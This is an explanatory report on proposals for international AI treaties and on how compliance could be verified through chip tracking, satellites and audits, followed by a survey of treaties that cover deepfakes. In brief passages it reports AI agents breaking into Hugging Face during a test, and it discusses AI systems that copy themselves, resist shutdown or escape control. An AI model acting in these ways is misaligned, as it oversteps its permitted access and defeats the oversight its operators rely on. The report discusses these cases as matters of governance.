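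Some of the same governments took a further step in Paris on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Google, Meta or the Chinese developers. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish their evaluation results, except for sensitive findings, in a standard format and to create a public repository for them.

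A declaration can include companies directly, which a treaty among states normally cannot. The Paris text also commits its signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards, but each country's own authorities establish or recognise those standards, so a government with weak ones could sign without changing them. The work on common tests may matter more in the long run, because negotiators can write a treaty around a test that laboratories already use much faster than they can invent a new test.

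In late November, Secretary-General Guterres asked states to develop an inclusive framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet that deadline.

### Red lines by the end of 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the General Assembly in September 2025, urged governments to agree on international limits for AI, with robust means of enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, announced it in New York. As of 5 December 2026, governments had not adopted such an agreement and were not negotiating one.

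A red line forbids a particular use of AI or a particular behaviour by an AI system, whatever the size of the model. The call left governments to choose the red lines, but gave as examples bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and releasing systems that can copy themselves without permission or that their operators cannot shut down. States would have to outlaw these things at home and punish violations.

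Rivals can sometimes agree on red lines, a short list of things that none of them wants, even when they disagree about most other things. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Red lines can also remain useful when technology changes. The Biological Weapons Convention does not list permitted laboratory techniques, so it covers genetic methods that did not exist when states negotiated it.

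Some red lines would partly duplicate existing law. The ban on using AI to develop biological weapons that Dario Amodei suggested to the Security Council would repeat duties that most states already have. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop these weapons by any means, and resolution 1540 requires them to outlaw such work by private groups. The new and useful part would be a duty to make AI companies prevent their models from helping anyone develop these weapons.

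Unintended behaviour is harder to prohibit. OpenAI did not tell its agents to break into Hugging Face, so a law against deliberately releasing a dangerous system would not have covered that incident. A red line against AI systems that escape control would need a second rule requiring developers to take precautions, such as testing models on a properly isolated computer and stopping if a model fails. Governments would then have to resume the argument over technical standards that a short list of bans was supposed to avoid.

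### Draft treaties to halt superintelligence

Some researchers think that governments should stop companies from building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, until people know how to control it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is the fullest draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has worked on this danger for more than two decades, and proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and forbid dangerous research. People could keep using current AI applications that are safe.

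The draft's main limits are on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance and accept monitoring. Smaller runs would need no declaration. A stricter limit of 10²³ operations would apply to post-training, the further training that developers give a finished model to improve its skills.

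These numbers are low by industry standards. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took roughly three times the permitted maximum, and training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twenty times by outside estimates. The draft would therefore prevent anyone from training a new model on the scale of GPT-4, let alone current models.

States would also have to register and monitor any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a standard AI chip of 2023. The threshold is this low because a smaller cluster would be too slow to break the main limit within a useful time. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. However, someone could still break the limit by linking several smaller, hidden clusters.

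The usual objection to such thresholds is that they become outdated as algorithms improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much as one about 180 times larger had achieved five years earlier. To address this, the institute's draft would let a technical body change the limits and require states to prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

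The ban on research is the most intrusive part of the plan. Training a frontier model takes a large data center, but a mathematician can improve a training method with pen and paper, and an AI model can now do some of this work too. Governments would have to decide which ideas were dangerous and monitor the people able to develop them. But without the ban, the computing limits would slowly lose their effect as training methods improved, so a government that wants a lasting halt can't simply leave it out.

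The draft could also entrench the current leaders in AI. American and Chinese companies would keep the strong models they already have, while a company in Brazil or India could not lawfully train a rival. Governments without nuclear weapons have long complained of a similar inequality in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The draft is somewhat less unequal, because the leading AI companies would also have to stop making better models, and they would lose more than anyone else by stopping. Still, other countries would have good reason to demand access to the existing models in return.

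In *Multinational AGI Consortium*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed letting a single international institution develop advanced AI for the benefit of all its members and forbidding everyone else to develop it. The proposal resembles the American plan of 1946 for an international atomic authority, and it raises the same question of who would control the institution.

Supporters of a halt have a strong argument if they are right about the danger. Most other proposals rely on learning from incidents, which is how aviation became safe. If a superintelligent system could escape permanently, the first serious incident might leave nobody able to learn from it. A single limit on training would also be simpler to enforce than a judgment about whether each new model is safe.

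Even so, a halt would give up the large benefits that better models could bring. Frontier models have recently produced major results in mathematics and found serious weaknesses in software before attackers did. The draft also depends on the two governments least likely to accept it at present. Scher and colleagues concede that "there does not yet exist the political will".

Enforcing the draft treaty would also be dangerous. It provides for sanctions against a state that pursues superintelligence and, as a last resort, for sabotage or military action, even if that state never joined. The treaty could not make such an attack lawful, because the UN Charter prevails over other treaties and forbids force against another state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation.

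### Licences and the certification of countries

Governments could instead require companies to get a licence before they train or release a powerful model. On behalf of the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) called in *Statement* for such licences, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors. Countries would close their markets to companies that could not meet basic safety requirements.

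Aguirre addressed these demands to every country separately, and a state can adopt them without waiting for a treaty. To get a licence, companies would have to "guarantee" that their systems are controllable and safe. The UN's scientific panel has found that no scientific guarantee exists for AI agents. Read literally, the requirement would stop frontier development until someone found such a guarantee. A workable licence would have to require strong evidence of safety and specify how much is enough.

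Companies can avoid national licensing by moving to a country without it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a treaty system to address this. An international organisation would set minimum standards and certify countries whose regulation met them. Each country would still regulate its own companies. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

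Suppose a developer moved to a country with no AI regulator to train a model without safety tests. The organisation would refuse to certify that country, and a carmaker that used the model to design its vehicles could not sell them in member states. The developer would lose its best customers, and the host government would have a reason to regulate.

Aviation already works partly like this. The United States checks whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards, and airlines from countries that fail cannot open new routes to America. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, has influence even though its recommendations are not legally binding. It publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. Kida and Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that listing reduced the money flowing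 into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its economic output.

That figure shows how effective the method is and how much harm it can do. Many of the countries on the grey list have been poor ones that lacked trained officials. A certification system for AI could likewise shut out a government that had no dangerous models but could not afford a regulator. To address a similar problem, the parties to the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and a fund to pay for the change. An AI treaty could also impose far fewer obligations on countries that host no frontier developer, currently nearly all of them.

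A harder problem would arise if the United States stayed outside. Members would have to refuse goods made with American AI, or at least threaten to, which would hurt their own businesses and invite retaliation. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which model had helped to design a car. The system could work well against a small country that offered itself as a refuge, but it would work against the largest producer only if most of the world's big markets acted together. It also covers only civilian AI, so it would not limit what armies could build.

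### An agency for AI

People who propose an international AI agency often name an existing agency as a model without saying which of its powers the new one should have. Balakrishnan mentioned both the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards and coordinates the use of radio frequencies, and the IAEA. In July 2026, Chesterman and Hall (2026) called for an agency in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* because they considered AI too important to leave to a few companies or powerful states. They were responding to Sam Altman, who had just proposed a forum led by the United States, which they conceded was "not nothing".

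National regulators decide who may build a nuclear reactor. The IAEA publishes safety standards, helps countries use nuclear technology, and sends inspectors to check that they do not divert material to weapons. If a country breaks its promises, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council. If an AI agency followed this model, a permanent member of the Council could therefore veto action in the most serious cases.

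The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's agency for air travel, is a better model for rules that need frequent revision. Its council of 36 states adopts technical standards by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of all members object. A country that cannot follow a standard has to notify the others of the difference. A similar system for AI would let experts replace an outdated test without reopening the treaty, but it would also let governments opt out of any standard they disliked.

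An AI treaty could attract poorer states by copying a bargain from the nuclear system. Countries that accept nuclear inspections get help with civilian nuclear technology. Since 1992 the main suppliers have generally refused to sell reactors and fuel to countries that do not, with exceptions for the five recognised nuclear powers and, since 2008, India. An AI agency could similarly give its members cheap access to computing power and safe models. This would meet Balakrishnan's demand that every state have a meaningful stake, but rich members or companies would have to pay for it, and none has offered enough.

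### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted a *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* in May 2024. Governments outside Europe took part in the negotiations and can join. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed the convention when it opened for signature in September 2024.

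The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. In mid-2025 it had more than a dozen signatures and no ratifications. The United States signed it under the Biden administration, but signing does not commit the country to ratifying.

The convention requires its parties to ensure that AI use respects human rights, democratic institutions and the rule of law. They must assess risks, give people a remedy when AI violates their rights, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. These duties apply fully to public authorities and companies acting for them. For all other companies, a government can either apply the convention's rules or address the risks by "other appropriate measures", which leaves it much more freedom.

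The exemptions matter most for frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For example, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face during an internal test. The convention would cover that test only if a lawyer could show that it endangered someone's rights, perhaps the privacy of Hugging Face's users.

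The convention has no computing threshold, no inspectors and no penalties of its own. Its parties report to a conference and leave enforcement to their national courts and regulators. It is still a useful precedent because it shows that democracies on several continents can agree on a legal text about AI. The parties could add a protocol on frontier models, but China and Russia did not take part in the negotiations and would have little reason to prefer this route over the UN.

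### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Duty on states | Trigger | Institution | Enforcement | What non-members lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | Report, cooperate and negotiate protocols | Set by each protocol | Conference of the parties | Mostly public pressure | A say in the protocols |
| Red lines | Outlaw listed uses and behaviours | The forbidden act | Undecided | "Robust", but unspecified | Undecided |
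| Halt (Scher and colleagues) | Ban large training runs and dangerous research | Ban above 10²⁴ operations; monitoring from 10²² | Coalition with a technical body | Inspections, sanctions, force as a last resort | Supplies of AI chips |
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Regulate companies to a minimum standard | A failed review of national regulation | Certifying organisation | Members' trade laws | Export markets and possibly chips |
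| Agency like the IAEA | Accept inspections | Facilities or models the treaty lists | Agency with inspectors | Report to the Security Council | Shared technology |
| Council of Europe convention | Protect rights when AI is used | Risk to rights, democracy or the rule of law | Conference of the parties | National courts and regulators | A vote in the conference |

The last column matters most because a treaty cannot bind a state that stays out and can only make staying out expensive. Certification and a halt would both do this through trade. Under any of the other plans, the countries that make chips and chip-making machines could also agree to restrict supplies. A framework convention or a declaration puts almost no pressure on outsiders, which is one reason governments find it easy to support.

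Negotiators could combine several of these ideas. A framework convention could require incident reports from the start, and its parties could add certification once they had common tests and included enough large markets. A halt would be much harder to add gradually, because it works only if every country able to build superintelligence stops at about the same time. Each would want proof that the others had stopped before it gave up its own lead.

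## Could compliance with a frontier AI treaty be checked?

To check whether a rival was complying with a treaty, a state would have to rely mainly on evidence about the rival's computer chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which outsiders can measure, whereas code and data leave almost no physical trace. With the methods available in 2026, inspectors could probably find a large data centre but could easily miss a small or well-hidden one.

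### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, assume that each country declares its large clusters of AI chips and what it uses them for. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

- The declared work took place as described.
- That work kept to the rules, for example because the model passed the required tests.
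- The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
- The country did not leave any large cluster out of its declaration.

A government that wants to cheat will exploit whichever of these tasks inspectors do worst, so closely supervising known data centres achieves little if a country can hide another one. The tasks are much the same whether a treaty limits training, requires safety tests or makes companies disclose their models, because inspectors always need to know which models, code and data the chips were using.

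Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This is plausible for declared data centres, given some more research, but finding undeclared ones is much harder.

### How nuclear inspectors do it

Baker and colleagues adapted their list from the IAEA's methods. States without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and facilities to the agency. Its inspectors then use measurements, seals and cameras to compare what entered and left each facility with what is still there.

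The agency also needs to know what amount of missing material matters. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts, from about a week for plutonium metal to several months for low-enriched uranium. These times help determine how often inspectors visit.

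Until the early 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on declared material. Then it emerged that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected facilities. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access, so they can also look for anything a state has left out of its declaration. The agency still offers only "credible assurances" and accepts that absolute assurance is impossible.

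The analogy between nuclear and AI inspection fails in several places. Physics fixes the amount of plutonium a bomb needs, but the computing needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth, whereas a chip that trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that forecast the weather. Most importantly, a trained model is a file that people can copy and carry abroad on a disk. Inspectors who find stolen plutonium can lock it up again, but copies of a model may remain elsewhere, and counting chips will not reveal them. An AI inspector therefore has to catch a violation before training ends.

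The five recognised nuclear powers also choose which of their own facilities to offer for IAEA inspection. A frontier AI treaty would have to cover the United States and China above all. American and Soviet arms control, in which each side inspected the other, is therefore a closer precedent than IAEA inspection.

### A training run of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose a treaty restricts training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more. One chip delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what an Nvidia H100 achieves in practice, would need nearly 8,000 years, or about 2.9 million days. A developer who wants to finish in 100 days therefore needs roughly 29,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server's power, they would draw about 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes.

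A site of that size is hard to hide from satellites because it has to get rid of its heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts. Such a centre can fit in a 2,000-square-metre building, but few buildings that small have the rows of cooling towers or large chillers it needs. A centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a supermarket or hospital, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which software found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it.

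The limits in proposed treaties range from 10²⁴ operations, in the draft by Scher and colleagues, to 10²⁷, in two other plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. The same calculation therefore gives very different targets for satellites to look for, depending on the limit.

| Training limit (operations) | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | No |
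| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | Probably not |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | Yes, unless well disguised |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 megawatts | Yes |

A patient violator could be harder to detect than the table suggests. A run of 10²⁶ operations on 7,000 chips would take almost fourteen months but draw just under 10 megawatts.

Satellite images also show only that a building exists. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023. Cryptocurrency mines use electricity in a similar way, so inspectors would still have to find out what each site was used for.

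### What would weaken the check

Better algorithms would let a developer use a smaller facility, which would be harder to detect. If the computing needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then after two years a developer could match the example with an eighth of the chips. A facility with about 3,600 chips drawing 5 megawatts would be too small for satellites to find reliably.

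Newer chips have a similar effect, since one Nvidia B200 has more computing power than two H100s. Chinese chips use more electricity for the same amount of computing, which makes them easier to detect. *Huawei Horinger*, a profile by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and draws 170 megawatts. That is about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing, around 50% more than in the example.

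A developer could also split the run among ten sites, each with 2,900 chips and drawing only 4 megawatts. Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, which used to require putting them in one place, but researchers are finding methods that need less communication. However, each additional site gives inspectors another chance to discover the violation. If they had an independent 25 per cent chance of discovering each site, the chance that all ten stayed hidden would be about 6 per cent.

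A treaty that counted only the computing used in training would also miss the computing used to run finished models. Many models give better answers if they work on a question for longer, so a developer could obey a limit on training and spend the computing on running the finished model instead. This gap would matter more over time. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its total AI computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

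Baker and colleagues conclude that nobody is likely to keep a given level of AI ability out of reach indefinitely. Checking compliance could still let governments understand the newest models and prepare defences before many others have those models.

### Which methods are ready?

| Method | What it could show | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Feasible for new chips; no international registry exists |
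| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a known building | Usable now |
| Satellite and power data | Where large data centres are | In use; unreliable for small sites |
| Network limits and monitors | Whether chips could be training a large model together | Needs research |
| Checks on training records | Whether a declared run was genuine | Needs research |
| Devices built into chips | What a chip has been running | Basic versions exist; secure ones need research |
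| Remote off switch under joint control | That chips run only with permission | Speculative |
| Whistleblower protection | Violations that insiders know about | Usable now; effect uncertain |

A registry would follow each AI chip from the factory to the data centre. This is practical for new chips because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Existing chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public sources link 15.7 million of some 20 million frontier chips to an owner, and they expect about a million to stay unaccounted for after further work. A million chips would be enough for more than 30 runs like the one in the example.

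Someone must also check that chips stay at their registered locations. A trusted server can send a chip a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, recommends combining this method with inspections but warns that it has significant shortcomings. One of the CSET researchers told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than this method did. But a chip that is switched off does not reply, and the method has little track record. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes it as "novel".

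On-site inspectors can count chips and check whether any are missing, but a count does not show what the chips are computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as deployable today, though they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding kind of audit, which includes taking sample chips apart and watching constantly for deception, is not yet feasible.

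Limits on networks could partly solve that problem. Chips serving a finished model usually work in small groups, so inspectors could restrict the connections between groups enough to prevent large-scale training while still letting the chips serve models. Baker and colleagues also describe monitors, examined by both sides, that would record the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work. Engineers could fit some versions to existing chips, but would first have to develop and test them. The network limits would be less effective against training methods that need little communication between groups.

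Checks on training records work more like a tax audit. The developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, and inspectors rerun a random sample of the training between copies to see whether they get the same result. If a developer saved a copy every hour of the 100-day run and faked a tenth of the 2,400 hourly segments, inspectors who reran 24 segments would have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one fake. A cluster of 1,000 chips could rerun those 24 segments in about a month.

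The same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines, and a developer might produce false records that pass the audit. The audit also covers only what the developer declared, so inspectors would need power meters to see whether the chips had done extra work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes also reviewing declared runs for forbidden training methods and data, but this would not stop someone from developing such a method in a small secret data centre and using it there.

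Devices built into chips could in principle reveal the most. A chip can block unapproved software and keep a signed log of what it does. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced related features to protect their customers' data. Those features probably would not withstand tampering by a government that owned the chips and could take them apart, and China has little reason to trust an American chip to report its activities accurately. A jointly controlled off switch would require even more trust, because whoever seized control of it could shut down another country's AI.

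Whistleblowers could expose violations without any new technology. A large training run involves many people, and a treaty could oblige governments to protect anyone who reports a violation. Baker and colleagues think the effect of whistleblowing would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that such reports can come late. Western governments learned its true scale from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, in 1989, seventeen years after Moscow had signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

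Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors, and five include whistleblower protection. The proposals focus more on supervising known chips than on finding hidden ones, although enforcement is likely to fail first with hidden chips.

### Chip smuggling as a test

US restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China, in place since October 2022, are the closest thing to a trial of chip tracking. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. That would be enough for 23 runs like the example at once. The true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling is detected.

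Simple accounting uncovered some large gaps. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference does not prove that the rest went to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a similar gap in trade statistics for 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nuclear inspectors use a similar method, but here it found the gaps after the chips had gone.

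American officials have also secretly placed tracking devices in some AI chip shipments, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Gregory Allen told Congress that when inspectors announced a visit, some smugglers relabelled other servers to deceive them, much as a nuclear cheat might put dummy fuel in a storage pond. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found in September that restricted chips were still reaching China through universities and South-East Asian intermediaries.

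The proposed Chip Security Act in the US Congress would require exported chips to have security features, which could include regular location checks, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that location alone reveals little about how a chip is being used, because a processor in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with links to China. The objection is fair, so location checks would have to be combined with checks on what the chips were doing.

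The smuggling record suggests that a treaty would be hard to enforce, but export controls were enforced under nearly the worst possible conditions. The chips were not designed to report their location, the American export control agency had few staff for the job, and selling smuggled chips is legal in China. Under a treaty, China would have agreed to the rules and would have to enforce them at home. Chips already smuggled would remain a problem, since their owners have good reason not to disclose them. Negotiators could offer an amnesty for chips that owners declare when the treaty takes effect.

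### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that governments may not restrain their own companies unless they can see that rivals are doing the same. But giving inspectors more access also exposes more to theft. A model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train is a file that a spy could copy in hours, and the model's code could show a competitor how to build a better one. Armies have the same worry about letting foreigners examine the software in their weapons.

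Baker and colleagues suggest a small computing centre that both governments have inspected and guard together. The developer's model and records would go in, and only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail" would come out. Britain's AI Security Institute has already tried something related with Anthropic, using protected hardware to test a model confidentially. In a treaty between rivals, though, each side would have to be sure that nobody had hidden a back door in the equipment. A government that had complied but received a "fail" would also have little to defend itself with, because the answer would come without details.

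Disclosing locations should be easier, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Military data centres would be harder to deal with. If a treaty exempted them, states could use any of them to hide forbidden training, but without an exemption many armed forces would oppose the treaty.

A complete shutdown of a site would avoid much of this conflict, because inspectors can confirm that chips have no power without seeing any code. A halt is therefore easier to check at a known data centre than a rule that permits some models and forbids others. But a halt is harder to check than such a rule at unknown sites, because a low threshold means inspectors must find far smaller clusters.

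*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. This approach is sensible because a method that works only between friendly governments is of little use for a frontier AI treaty.

### How good is good enough?

Governments have signed arms control treaties without perfect ways to check compliance. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles and relied mainly on satellites to monitor each other. In 1988 Paul Nitze, an American negotiator, told the Senate that a treaty is adequately checked if one side can detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the violator its benefit.

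In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026) describes a case in which the checks did not seem good enough. In early 1963, the only obstacle to a ban on all nuclear tests was that Washington and Moscow disagreed on the number of yearly inspections on Soviet territory. The Americans wanted at least seven, and the Soviets offered no more than three. That summer they settled for a ban that in effect covered only the tests they could already detect from outside. It left underground tests, which were the hardest to tell from earthquakes, for later.

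Negotiators on AI could do the same by choosing a limit that matches the available checks. With a limit of 10²⁷ operations, a violator would need a site drawing about 400 megawatts, or many smaller ones. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, which still leaves many months to detect one by satellite. With a limit of 10²⁴ operations, a violator would need only a few hundred chips in an ordinary building.

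Nitze's standard also depends on what a successful cheat would gain. Under a treaty that required safety tests and incident reports, one hidden model would be dangerous but would probably not put its owner far ahead, because everyone else could keep developing theirs. Inspections, satellite images and whistleblowers might be enough to start such a treaty. Under a worldwide halt, a government with a hidden cluster of 50,000 chips could be the only one still advancing. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a cluster of that size if its owner carefully conceals it, so a halt would need much better detection than anyone has publicly demonstrated.

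## Which existing treaties cover deepfakes?

No global treaty mentions deepfakes, but several cover harm that people do with them. The UN Convention against Cybercrime comes closest to a general treaty, but it is not yet in force. The Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty, the Budapest Convention of 2001, is in force and has about 80 parties. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 protects privacy, reputation and free speech, and the laws of war limit how armies may deceive each other. These treaties give very different results in four typical cases.

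| Case | Does the UN cybercrime convention reach it? | Treaties already in force |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated sexual image of an adult | Probably not | Covenant: states must protect privacy and reputation |
| Cloned voice in a bank fraud | Yes, if someone loses property | Organized crime convention, if a gang works across borders; Budapest Convention in part |
| False video of a candidate | No, unless the offender also hacks a computer | Covenant: states must hold genuine elections and protect free speech |
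| Faked surrender order in war | No, with the same exception | Laws of war: usually a lawful ruse |

### A convention with three ratifications

The General Assembly adopted the cybercrime convention in December 2024, after more than five years of negotiation, according to the United Nations' *UN General Assembly adopts landmark convention on cybercrime* (2024). It opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. States can sign until 31 December 2026, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), and can still join after that. The convention had 96 signatures but only three ratifications by 4 December 2026, and it will take effect 90 days after the 40th ratification. The United States has not signed, Propp notes.

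The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam in its entry *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*. Qatar declared that it does not consider itself bound by Articles 14, 15 and 16, which cover sexual offences, because they contradict Islamic law, its own legislation and its social values. Only two states have therefore fully accepted the part of the convention most relevant to deepfakes.

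### A cloned voice in a bank fraud

Article 13 of the *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (Council of the European Union, 2025) requires states to punish anyone who causes a loss of property through "deception as to factual circumstances" over a computer system, in order to gain money or other property dishonestly. The method of deception does not matter. Peralta Gutiérrez's *Discussion Paper on Deepfakes and Criminal Law* (2026), a draft for a Council of Europe working group, describes a typical case. The engineering company Arup lost more than $25 million after an employee joined a video call with AI-generated copies of senior executives, who asked for urgent transfers. Using a cloned voice to persuade a bank clerk to send money also fits Article 13.

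If the clerk hangs up, there is no loss and the caller has only attempted the offence. States may punish an attempt but are not required to. The convention's article on criminal tools covers software made for hacking but not software made for fraud, so a person who sells voice-cloning software to fraudsters is liable only as an accomplice to a particular fraud.

Forgery under Article 12 covers only false data that someone intends others to accept or act on "for legal purposes" as if they were authentic, so it excludes a false video that only embarrasses someone. A fake identity video for opening a bank account would probably qualify, as would fabricated evidence. Peralta Gutiérrez mentions a California housing dispute in which the judge identified a video as AI-generated.

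Victims of voice-cloning fraud already have some protection. The UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime of 2000, which has more than 190 parties, covers cross-border fraud by an organised group if the maximum sentence is at least four years. The Budapest Convention's article on fraud covers manipulating data or interfering with a computer, but not deceiving a person. The new convention would cover such deception, including by swindlers who work alone. It would also require each party to run a 24-hour contact point, which matters because stolen money can cross several borders within hours.

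### Images of children who do not exist

Article 14 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime requires states to criminalise producing, sharing and possessing sexual material that "depicts, describes or represents" anyone under 18, including in simulated sexual activity. This wording is broad enough to cover AI-generated images, but paragraph 3 lets a state limit the offence to material that represents "an existing person".

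A state that uses this option must still punish fakes made from a real child's photograph, such as those in the Spanish town of Almendralejo, where minors used an AI app to "undress" pictures of girls from social media. It need not punish images of an invented child. Danish police found a producer who sold AI-generated abuse material by subscription, and the investigation uncovered tens of thousands of synthetic images. Under paragraph 3, another country could treat the same business as lawful if none of the images showed a real child.

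Iran and the Democratic Republic of the Congo asked the negotiating committee to delete the paragraph. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2024) records that the committee rejected the request by 94 votes to 51, with 10 abstentions. The United States, whose Supreme Court had ruled in 2002 that Congress could not ban all virtual images made without a real child, voted with the majority. Under the option, police who find a realistic image may have to establish whether the child exists before they can prosecute.

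An older treaty, a 2000 protocol to the Convention on the Rights of the Child, goes at least as far. It has more than 170 parties and requires states to outlaw "any representation, by whatever means" of a child in real or simulated explicit sexual activity. In 2019 the experts who monitor the protocol urged states to apply this ban to realistic images of children who do not exist, but their advice is not binding.

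### A fabricated sexual image of an adult

A press release from UN Iraq promotes the UN cybercrime convention as the first treaty to criminalise sharing intimate images without consent. Article 16 defines such an image as a "visual recording of a person" whose sexual parts are exposed or who is engaged in sexual activity. The image must also have been "private at the time of the recording", and the person must still have had a reasonable expectation of privacy when someone shared it.

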